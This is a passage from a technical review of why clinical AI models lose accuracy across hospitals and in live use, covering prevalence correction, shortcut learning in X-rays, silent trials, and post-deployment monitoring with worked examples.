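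Measurement can change when a clinic uses the weight patients report instead of weighing them. This mainly affects calibration if everyone understates their weight by the same amount, but it also worsens the model's ranking of patients if some understate it much more than others. Butler and colleagues add that in healthcare several parts of the distribution usually change at once.

### Correcting for a different prevalence

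Suppose developers built a diagnostic model at a hospital where 20% of patients had the disease, and a clinic where only 5% have it wants to use the model. Bayes' theorem splits the odds of disease for a patient with findings X into two factors:

odds given X = overall odds × [P(X given disease) / P(X given no disease)]

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the findings are in patients with the disease than in those without it. If this ratio is the same at the hospital and the clinic, only the overall odds of disease need to change. Those odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 at the hospital and 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053 at the clinic, so the clinic should multiply the model's odds by 0.053/0.25, or about 0.21.

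The correction changes a stated risk of 50%, or odds of 1, to odds of 0.21, which is a risk of 0.21/1.21, or about 17%. It changes 80% to 46% and 20% to 5%. Without it, a clinic that treats patients above a 20% risk would treat some whose real risk is only about 5%. The correction adds the same amount to every logit, so it changes the calibration intercept but not the slope or the ranking of patients by risk.

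The correction assumes that patients with the disease look the same in both places, and that patients without it do too. This assumption is plausible for two similar hospitals in a season when an infection is more common at one of them. It often fails between a hospital and general practice, because hospital patients are typically sicker or a general practitioner has already selected them for referral, while patients in general practice tend to be at an earlier stage of the disease.

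For example, the stated 50% might have come from a finding that is present in 80% of hospital patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, a likelihood ratio of 4. If only 40% of the clinic's patients with the disease have developed the finding yet, the ratio is 2 and the real risk is about 10%. The corrected 17% is much closer than 50% but still too high.

The assumption is also harder to defend when a model predicts future events, and Butler and colleagues limit this reasoning to diagnosis. A disease causes its symptoms, so the symptoms may look the same however common the disease is. But a death next month does not cause today's blood pressure. When more patients die at one hospital than at another, the usual reason is that the patients or their treatment differ.

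### Shortcut learning in chest X-rays

Deep networks that read images can fail because of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of the disease, such as a marker that one hospital puts on its X-rays. The network then does well on new images from the same source but badly on images from elsewhere, and adjusting the odds cannot fix this.

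Zech, Badgeley and colleagues provided early evidence of this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia, using chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They then tested each network on X-rays of other patients from these two hospitals and on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana.

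| AUROC by training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both combined | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.733 at one hospital and 0.805 at the other. The gap arises mainly because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. The AUROC compares each patient who has pneumonia with each patient who doesn't. In roughly three-quarters of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ignored the X-ray and gave every patient the average pneumonia rate at their hospital reached 0.861.

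Another network identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It used the metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on test data from those hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on test data from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The widening gap is convincing, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the drop there could partly be chance.

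The prevalence correction would not have been safe here either. Mount Sinai's positive cases included those where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so the patients labeled as having pneumonia were not comparable across hospitals.

Early in the covid-19 pandemic, some developers took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another. A network can then get every answer right by recognising which collection an X-ray came from. DeGrave and Janizek, researchers at the University of Washington, call this worst-case confounding. They made hundreds of slight variations on a design typical of the published models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

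The Allen School (2021) reports that the accuracy of models for detecting covid-19 in chest X-rays fell by half on images from other hospital systems. Heat maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted text markers and the corners of the image instead of, or as well as, the lungs. Performance also fell when the researchers trained networks on images from a single region, which they had expected to be less prone to confounding. Doctors probably rarely used such models, because they mostly diagnosed covid-19 with a laboratory test.

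Some shortcuts work at every hospital, so external validation may not reveal them. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites a network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so this network might well perform well in external validation. But doctors in an emergency department need to find the collapsed lungs that nobody has treated yet. The drain reveals the diagnosis to the network, much as antibiotic orders did for version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model.

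### Current foundation models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on huge, varied data and adaptable to many tasks. In pathology, these models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve of them with older convolutional networks. The foundation models did consistently better on distorted images and unfamiliar data, but the largest were no more robust than the medium-sized ones.

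Pathology foundation models still pick up a lot of information about which institution an image came from. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) tests this by giving models a reference tissue image and two others, one of the same tissue class from a different institution and one of a different class from the same institution. The model should rate the image of the same class as more similar to the reference, and guessing would be right half the time. On a large cancer dataset, pathology foundation models were right only 18% to 44% of the time, so they matched the institution more often than the tissue. When all the images came from one institution, they were right 63% to 69% of the time. Language models that also process images did better across institutions.

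A model that picks up which hospital an image came from will not necessarily fail on that hospital's images. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pathology image-text pairs, on images from five hospitals. Three of the hospitals used the same scanner and served as the reference. The AUROC for detecting tumours was about 0.25 lower than the reference at a hospital with a Hamamatsu scanner, but 0.03 to 0.05 higher at one with a Philips scanner. By one measure, the Philips images differed from the reference about twice as much as the Hamamatsu images did.

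The size of a shift in the inputs therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it harms performance. The drop of 0.25 at one outside hospital shows that a current model's performance can fall that far, but two outside hospitals are too few to show how often this happens.

The evidence on chest X-rays is less clear. Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal features of MedCLIP, a model that learned from X-rays and reports. Their AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.840 when a drain was present and 0.812 when it was not, a much smaller gap than in the older network. The classifiers' confidence rose sharply in the later layers, a pattern that earlier work had linked to cues in one part of an image. However, the drain labels were unreliable. When the researchers inspected five images, three labelled as having no drain had one.

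*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, cautions that a model's predictions may not depend on the hospital even when its features reveal which hospital an image came from. Better evidence comes from changing the suspected cue, keeping the disease unchanged, and checking whether the prediction changes. *RoentMod* (2025) does this by editing real chest X-rays. Its results suggest that models trained to detect many findings at once may use one finding as a sign of another because the two often occur together, as fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart do.

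### The causal account of reliable inputs

Developers often cannot tell from statistics alone which inputs will stay reliable, because different causes can produce the same change in the data. Butler and colleagues propose drawing a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and marking every variable that local conditions can alter. An input is stable if its relationship with the outcome does not depend on anything that varies between hospitals.

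One example from Butler and colleagues is a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. It could use p-tau217, a biomarker of Alzheimer's disease, and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms. At a clinic that prescribes donepezil late, patients who take it are already quite ill, so the prescription predicts severe dementia. A model trained there would overestimate the risk for patients who take donepezil at a clinic that prescribes it at the first signs. The biomarker is the safer input because it depends on the disease rather than the clinic's policy. But removing the prescription from the inputs makes the model less accurate at the original clinic, so Butler and colleagues accept that keeping it may be reasonable if the loss of accuracy at other clinics is small.

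They also describe a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs differ and try importance weighting, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble those at the second hospital. This does not help much, because the failure comes from the second hospital's different monitors.

Suppose a second hospital's monitors read blood pressure 10 points too low. A patient whose true pressure is 100 has a reading of 90, so a model trained at the first hospital treats this patient like people there whose pressure really was 90. Importance weighting gives those sicker people even more influence, and the predicted risk stays too high. Adding 10 points to every reading from the second hospital corrects this. But if its patients really did have lower blood pressure, adding 10 points would hide how ill they were. The readings could look the same in both situations,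 and the simplest way to tell them apart is to measure the same patients with both kinds of monitor.

The sepsis example is invented, so it illustrates the reasoning but cannot show that causal graphs improve predictions at real hospitals. To test that, researchers would need to choose a model's inputs in advance using a graph, then compare that model with one that uses every input, at hospitals that contributed no training data. The approach also depends on a correct graph, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete.

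Images are harder because a developer cannot simply delete an input. For example, dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and some do so more readily than others. To stop a network from relying on these marks, developers have to either paint them out of the photographs or train the network to ignore them.

### More varied data, invariant learning and local fine-tuning

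Training on data from more hospitals is the most obvious remedy. Zech and colleagues' network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on one. The improvement is encouraging, but with 39 cases it could be chance. Their experiment with artificial disease rates also shows that pooling is risky if the disease is much more common at one hospital, because a network can learn to recognise the hospital. Giving both hospitals the same rate removed almost all of the gap between internal and outside performance. Developers cannot equalise the rates when all the positive images come from one source, as in the covid-19 collections.

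Invariant learning trains a model to ignore where an image came from. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) applied it to ten pathology foundation models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. The models' average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. This index is higher when the images a model treats as similar share the same biology and not just the same hospital.

The change was especially clear when Phikon-v2 was tested on lymph node images from five Dutch hospitals. Before fine-tuning, the images clustered by scanner, so those from the three hospitals that shared a scanner formed a single group. They did not cluster at all by whether they contained cancer. After fine-tuning, they clustered by whether they contained cancer and no longer by hospital, even though the fine-tuning used no data from these five hospitals.

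The gain in accuracy was much smaller. Across 63 tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting survival, the average score for the ten models rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Invariance did not reduce accuracy overall, but a large rise in the robustness index does not imply a similar rise in correct diagnoses. The researchers work at Waiv, the company that released two of the improved models, so independent tests would be useful.

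Removing every trace of the hospital or machine may not always be a good idea. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that these variables can be related to how ill patients are. At Mount Sinai, for example, doctors ordered portable X-rays for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so the type of machine used gave some information about their condition.

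Local fine-tuning continues a model's training on the new hospital's data. In *nnFoundation* (2026), outside institutions adapted a foundation model for three-dimensional scans without giving its developers access to their data. Starting from the foundation model worked better than training from scratch, especially with little data, though the benefit varied between sites. This comparison shows that the earlier training helped, but not how much fine-tuning on local data improved the model.

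Local data can contain shortcuts too. A network could tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% versus 33%).

None of these studies compares the remedies with each other. A hospital with enough labelled data could reasonably start with local fine-tuning, because it can measure the benefit on its own later patients.

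### Sepsis Watch in a second health system

Duke University Hospital uses a deep learning model called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department. The model combines fixed information such as demographics with changing information such as vital signs and medication, and updates each patient's risk every hour, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. The Duke team's paper, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, covers a single centre and leaves the model's performance elsewhere to future work.

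Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. These values are higher overall than those Wong and colleagues found for version 2 of the Epic model, but the two studies may have defined sepsis and selected patients differently.

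The Summa study also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.177 to 0.252. This area is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, so at a typical threshold about four out of five alerts would be false, even though the model ranked patients very well.

The model may have succeeded partly because it moved from one emergency department to others, where staff take similar measurements at a similar point in a patient's illness. The result is more impressive because the visits took place in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic was changing who came to hospital. However, Sendak, who led the earlier study at Duke, is also an author of this one. The review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* also describes results like these as uncommon.

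### Whether a model can ever be validated

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) object, as Collins and colleagues do, to calling any model "validated". They expect performance to vary because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. On this view, Valan and colleagues showed that Sepsis Watch ranked patients well in four departments in 2020 and 2021, but another hospital still has to check how well it performs there.

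Regulators can approve a model even though their evidence comes from past patients and cannot prove that it will work everywhere and forever. Blood tests and drugs are approved without such proof too. Regulators can limit approval to a particular purpose, type of patient and type of equipment, and require hospitals to check the model before and during use. Laboratories already do something similar when they regularly test an approved blood analyser on samples with known values.

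These checks are hardest for small hospitals, which may need years to collect enough events. Until then they have to rely mostly on results from elsewhere, and the range of those results is more useful than the average. If a model's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84 at twenty varied hospitals, a similar hospital can expect something close to that. If the AUROC varied as widely as it did for version 1 of the Epic model, the hospital has little idea what to expect and should test the model locally before switching it on.

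## From retrospective to live performance

Testing a model on a hospital's own past patients removes differences between hospitals, but stored records can still differ from the data the model receives when it runs live. By the time researchers extract a patient's record, staff have corrected entries, late results have arrived and coders have added diagnoses. The performance gap is a model's performance on stored data minus its performance in live use.

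Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, split this gap into two parts. One part is due to time, because patients and treatments change between the period the stored data covers and the period of live use. The other is due to infrastructure shift, where the live system obtains or processes data differently from the research database.

### Splitting the gap into time and infrastructure

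The method uses an earlier year of stored data, the data the model received during the live year, and the same live year extracted again later from the research database:

time part = performance (earlier year, stored) − performance (live year, stored)

infrastructure part = performance (live year, stored) − performance (live year, live)

The middle term cancels when the two parts are added, which leaves the total gap.

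Ötles and colleagues applied this to a logistic regression at the University of Michigan. The model estimated each adult inpatient's risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals, every day. They trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, using 8,070 yes-or-no inputs. They hid the live scores from staff.

| | 2019–20, stored | 2020–21, stored | 2020–21, live |
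|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 25,341 | 26,864 | 26,864 |
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

The total gap in AUROC was 0.011, made up of −0.005 from time and 0.016 from infrastructure. The negative time part means the model ranked patients slightly better in the later year. Neither the total gap (95% confidence interval −0.033 to 0.056) nor the infrastructure part was statistically significant. There were only 157 infections in the first year and 188 in the second, too few to measure such small differences.

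The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A prediction of 30% gives a squared difference of 0.49 if the patient has the event and 0.09 if not, so lower scores are better. Time contributed much more to the increase in the score than infrastructure did (0.023 compared with 0.003), and the confidence interval for the total increase excludes zero.

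These Brier scores are very high for such a rare infection, although Ötles and colleagues call the model's calibration fair. Giving every patient a 0.7% risk would produce a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's risk scores, taken as the highest from each stay, were therefore far too high to read as probabilities. Because so few patients were infected, most of the increase in the Brier score must come from higher risk scores for uninfected patients. That would also help explain why the PPV at a fixed threshold fell from 3.6% to 2.6%.

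### Why live data differ from stored data

When the researchers compared the live and stored versions of the live year's data, 77% of the inputs differed at least once, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. To find out which differences mattered, they replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the stored version, using data from the first half of the live period. Replacing medication history from the previous 90 days raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. Replacing current medications raised it to 0.774, and replacing vital signs lowered it to 0.766, although changes this small could be chance.

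Medication records change because doctors change their plans. Suppose a doctor orders a week of antibiotics on Monday and cancels the order on Tuesday. The live model receives an order for the full course on Monday, but a researcher who extracts the record a month later may see a cancelled order. The Michigan team responded by replacing the orders with records of the doses nurses had given, which arrive later but change less.

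When nurses enter vital signs late and backdate them, the stored record also makes the readings look available earlier than they were. At Michigan, the flag marking a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. Some differences were simpler to fix, such as two programs translating the same ward locations into different codes.

Data feed failures can also interrupt a live model. The Michigan model produced no scores on 10 of 356 days because of a problem with the feed of admissions and transfers. The live and stored versions of a patient's highest score differed by more than 0.5 in only 46 stays, but 41 of those included many days when the system had failed. These failures barely affect an average over 26,864 stays, even though those patients could have gone a week without a warning.

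Diagnosis codes cause a larger problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains that coders usually enter them for billing after discharge, and that the codes do not record when the doctor made the diagnosis. Even so, *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 40.2% of published models for predicting outcomes within a hospital stay used these codes. The study's own models, trained on the codes, predicted death in hospital very accurately, but their most important predictors included the codes for brain death and palliative care. A live model would not have those codes in time for a useful prediction.

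Infrastructure can matter even more for models that read images, although Ötles and colleagues expected it to matter less. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a deep network at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that uses ultrasound images to predict which swollen kidneys in infants have a blockage that will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data but 0.50 in a silent trial, where the network flagged every kidney.

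The team first suspected that the patients were different. Infants in the silent trial were younger, and a larger share of the blocked kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.84, so file format explains most of the drop.

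The team had used the silent trial to find this fix, so they needed new patients to test it properly. They added the first trial's data to the training set, retrained the network, and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The AUROC was 0.92, with 99% sensitivity but only 52% specificity, so the network still flagged about half of the kidneys that had no blockage.

### Google's retinal screening in Thailand

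Images can also be too poor for a model to read. Google developed a deep learning system that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. All were clear enough to grade, so the test could not measure how often the system would reject a photograph in a clinic.

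Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. Nurses had previously sent photographs to a specialist and waited up to ten weeks for a result. The system could in principle respond within ten minutes. But it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* in MIT Technology Review. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

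Patients whose images the system rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images before anyone was referred.

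Later results from the programme were good. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested the system live on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system's sensitivity for vision-threatening disease was 91.4% and its specificity was 95.4%. The retina specialists who checked the same images had a similar specificity but a lower sensitivity of 84.8%.

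The programme's live results were also close to its results on stored data. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier Thai study in which sensitivity for vision-threatening disease was 95.0% at a first screening and 90.1% at a second, with a specificity of about 98%. The live sensitivity is between the two Thai figures, and the live specificity is two or three percentage points lower than the Thai one.

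Brant and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google, evaluated the same system in India after it had screened about 600,000 people. In a sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites, sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. These figures exclude ungradable photographs and those on which the expert graders could not agree.

The system still could not grade 20.9% of photographs, compared with 13.1% for the experts, and the rate was 32.5% in patients over 60. If severe disease is equally common in gradable and ungradable photographs, the system would identify only about 77% of severe cases from a single photograph. Finding the rest would depend on staff taking another photograph, dilating the pupil or referring the patient. Developers can make the system reject fewer photographs, but it would then probably make more mistakes on those it accepts.

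### How to run a silent trial

In a silent trial, the hospital stores the model's live predictions without showing them to clinicians and later compares them with what happened. Researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a six-month silent trial of a model that predicted how long children would stay in the hospital's heart services. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions.

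A hospital that also saves the inputs exactly as the model received them can later extract the data for the same period again and calculate how much of the gap comes from infrastructure. It can use the trial to check practical matters too. The Toronto team compared results by sex and ultrasound machine, surveyed families about the use of AI in their care, and found that producing a prediction took less than a minute.

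The trial has to last long enough to include a useful number of events. The Michigan hospital has more than 1,000 beds, yet after a year of live data the confidence interval for the AUROC still ran from 0.737 to 0.801. A hospital a tenth of the size would see about 19 infections in a year, and its interval would be roughly three times as wide.

*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of a gradient-boosted tree model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment at the University Hospital of Zurich. The AUROC was 0.65 on stored data and 0.61 in 13 months of live use, covering 5,882 appointments. The stored test set was a random sample from the same years as the training data, so that test did not measure the effect of any change over time.

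The mix of appointments changed over time. Prostate scans rose from 2–3% of appointments in the training period to 5% in the silent trial. Having no recorded reason for an appointment strongly predicted a missed visit, and the share of such appointments fell from about 13–15% between 2015 and 2019 to 5–6% by the time staff began acting on the predictions in 2023. McMahon and colleagues think such changes explain part of the drop, but they did not separate the effects of time and infrastructure.

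They also had to work out from the scheduling system's history which patients had missed an appointment. Their first attempt matched manually collected records only 59.0% of the time, and later corrections raised this to 99.7%. Without this check, they could have compared live predictions with the wrong outcomes.

The drop was larger for a system based on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model. It reads clinical notes to find harmful side effects of cancer immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the lungs or heart. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, report that its F1 score for current side effects was 0.92 on 263 stored notes but 0.72 in a three-month silent trial on 884 notes.

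Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to a wider range of patients and symptoms, new note templates and differences in how clinicians write. F1 also depends partly on PPV, so it can fall simply because side effects are rarer in the live notes. The live figure combines how well the system identified a side effect, its cause and the doctor's certainty about that cause. Combining them probably does not explain the drop, because each scored 0.92 or 0.93 separately on stored notes.

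### What silent trials can miss

A silent trial doesn't test how clinicians respond to warnings, and it can also make a correct warning look wrong. For example, a model may correctly flag a deteriorating patient after a nurse has noticed the problem. If timely treatment prevents the predicted event, the evaluator counts the warning as a false alarm.

Some practical problems appear only when people rely on a system's results. A silent trial in Thailand could have counted rejected photographs and measured upload times, but it would not have shown nurses retaking photographs so that the system would accept them, or patients struggling to get time off work for a second visit.

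Many silent trials do not examine even the problems they could detect. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) covered 75 articles published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported measures such as the AUROC and PPV. Far fewer described checking the outputs against the actual clinical status of patients on site, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The articles also included relatively little about how staff would use the tools.

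The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials and no agreement among researchers on what to call them. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that McCradden, who co-wrote the review, leads an international project to write guidelines and would like silent trials to become mandatory. The Toronto kidney model is a good argument for requiring them, because it seemed ready when tested on stored images, but a few months of silent use showed that it flagged everyone.

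### Whether models always get worse in live use

Some evidence suggests that deterioration in live use is very common. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Calibration drifted in all four, often before discrimination detectably changed. The deterioration was more closely associated with changes in which data were available, and when, than with changes in the patients. The study was observational and does not name the systems, so it is hard to know how widely its findings apply.

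But models do not always get worse on live data. In Michigan, the drop in AUROC was small enough to be due to chance, and monthly results differed significantly from the previous year's only in March and May. In Thailand, the retinal system's sensitivity was about the same live as on stored photographs. The Toronto network did slightly better in its second silent trial than in its original test, but only after the team had fixed the file format and retrained the network.

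These examples cannot show how large the gap usually is, because published studies are not a random sample of models. A hospital that abandons a model after a bad silent trial may never publish the results, which would make the typical gap look smaller than it is. But a dramatic failure with a clear cause, like the one in Toronto, may be more likely to be published than an uneventful trial, and that would make the gap look larger.

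## Monitoring and updating a model in use

A model that did well in a silent trial can get worse after the hospital starts using it, because laboratories change test kits, software updates alter data fields and doctors adopt new treatments. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a 2025 position paper, cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

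### What a hospital can watch, and how soon

A hospital can check a model's inputs and outputs as soon as the model runs, but it can't check accuracy and calibration until the outcomes are known. That takes hours for a sepsis alert and a year for a model that predicts hospital admissions over the next twelve months.

| What to watch | When | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
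| Inputs | At once | Missing vital signs, laboratory values on a new scale | Whether the predictions are worse |
| Outputs | At once | A sudden doubling of alerts | Whether the patients are sicker or the model is wrong |
| Accuracy and calibration | After the outcomes | Risks that are too high, or a worse ranking | The cause |

Hospitals can sometimes evaluate a model sooner by using an earlier outcome. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that a hospital with a model of 30-day survival could check how well the model predicts 5-day survival. This check would miss a decline that affects only predictions of later deaths.

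For image models, Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a monitor that gives the radiologist a confidence score for each output. The monitor can warn about a single scan without needing a trend across many scans, but false warnings add to the radiologist's workload and may reduce trust in the system.

To investigate a problem later, a hospital needs a record of what the model received and produced at the time. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format called MedLog. Each run of a model creates a record with nine fields: a timestamped header, the model version, the user, the patient, the inputs, intermediate results, the output, the outcome and any feedback from staff. Software can add the outcome months later.

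One of the four pilots used a deep network that estimates the severity of tetanus from a sensor worn by the patient. The logs showed that alerts increased as patients got worse but stayed frequent while they recovered. More than 70% of the patients in the tetanus training data came from studies that stopped recording after about five days, so the data covered little of the recovery period. The pilot had only 15 patients, but staff could see the pattern without waiting for a formal study of accuracy.

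### The new test kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a gradient-boosted tree model with 48 inputs to predict which patients will need hospital admission within a year. Nurses contact high-risk patients first. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in one input, the patient's level of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. Investigators found that the laboratory had switched to a new test kit in March. The model used each patient's most recent result, so the shift spread gradually as patients had new tests.

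To measure the effect, Noori and colleagues ran the model on patients' data every three months until September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months without the correction, nearly 10% of patients would have had a risk score off by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1% by more than 1 point. Few patients would have moved up or down the nurses' list, although the same shift in a more influential input could have had a much larger effect.

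The alarm was still useful because it came months before anyone could have known the one-year outcomes of patients scored after the switch. But the laboratory presumably knew about the kit in March, and a message to the team running the model would have been faster than a statistical test. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* recommends that hospitals routinely flag IT changes that affect a model's inputs. It cites an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults around the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10, two versions of the standard diagnosis codes. The recorded prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories immediately shifted by more than 20%.

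### Lost accuracy without an input alarm

A model's performance can also fall without a visible change in its inputs. Mount Sinai in New York uses an Epic model to predict which patients will miss an appointment. During storms, floods and heat waves, missed appointments rose by about 5 percentage points, and the model's AUROC fell by up to 0.084 from its usual 0.646. An appointment booked weeks earlier probably looks the same in the record whether or not a storm arrives, so checking the inputs might well have revealed no change.

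Overall accuracy can also hide a failure in a small group. The model predicted that 31.7% of patients with evening appointments would miss them, but 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of all predictions.

A hospital can detect some failures only if it tracks the age of the data as well as the values. In Bern, a tree-based model called BEACON warns intensive care staff of circulatory failure. Among patients less than eight hours from circulatory failure, its average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last lactate test was under two hours old to 0.01 when the test was over 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that doctors order tests when they are worried. A nurse might be reassured by a falling score that mostly reflected the lack of a recent test. An earlier check on stored data had found only a minor effect, but it excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements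 were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Outcomes are often slow or expensive to establish, so a hospital may have true labels for only a few recent cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. The method tracks a model's average error since it went into use and raises an alarm when that average is clearly higher than the error measured beforehand plus a chosen tolerance.

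Experts label a few cases, and a second model labels many more. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

estimated error = A + (B − C)

- A is the error on the cases without expert labels, judged by the second model's labels.
- B is the error on the expert-labelled cases, judged by the experts' labels.
- C is the error on those same cases, judged by the second model's labels.

Suppose a network reads 1,600 chest X-rays, a second model is used to check all the readings, and radiologists check 100 of them. On those 100, the network made 11 errors according to the second model and 15 according to the radiologists, so the second model understates the error rate by about 4 percentage points. On the other 1,500, the error rate according to the second model is 12%. The corrected estimate of the network's error rate is therefore 12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%.

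The radiologists' labels alone would give an estimate of 15%, with a standard error of about 3.6 points. If the second model misjudged only six of the 100 cases, the combined estimate would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. A poor second model doesn't bias the estimate, but it adds noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the second model less weight if its judgements agreed poorly with the true ones in earlier steps.

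Repeated checking makes false alarms likely. A hospital that runs an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. Zhang and colleagues instead calculate a lower limit for the average error that is designed to hold at all steps simultaneously. The alarm sounds only when this lower limit exceeds an upper limit for the original error plus the tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then no more than the sum of the error rates chosen for the two limits. Most of their experiments used 20% and 5%, so this chance could be as high as 25%. A hospital would probably want a lower figure, which would delay real alarms.

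The method makes no assumption about how the patients change or how good the second model is. It needs an error measure between 0 and 1, at least one true label at every step, and labelled cases that are a random sample of all cases at that step. The random sample may be the hardest requirement to meet. If a hospital has true labels only for patients who had a biopsy, the guarantee does not apply to everyone else.

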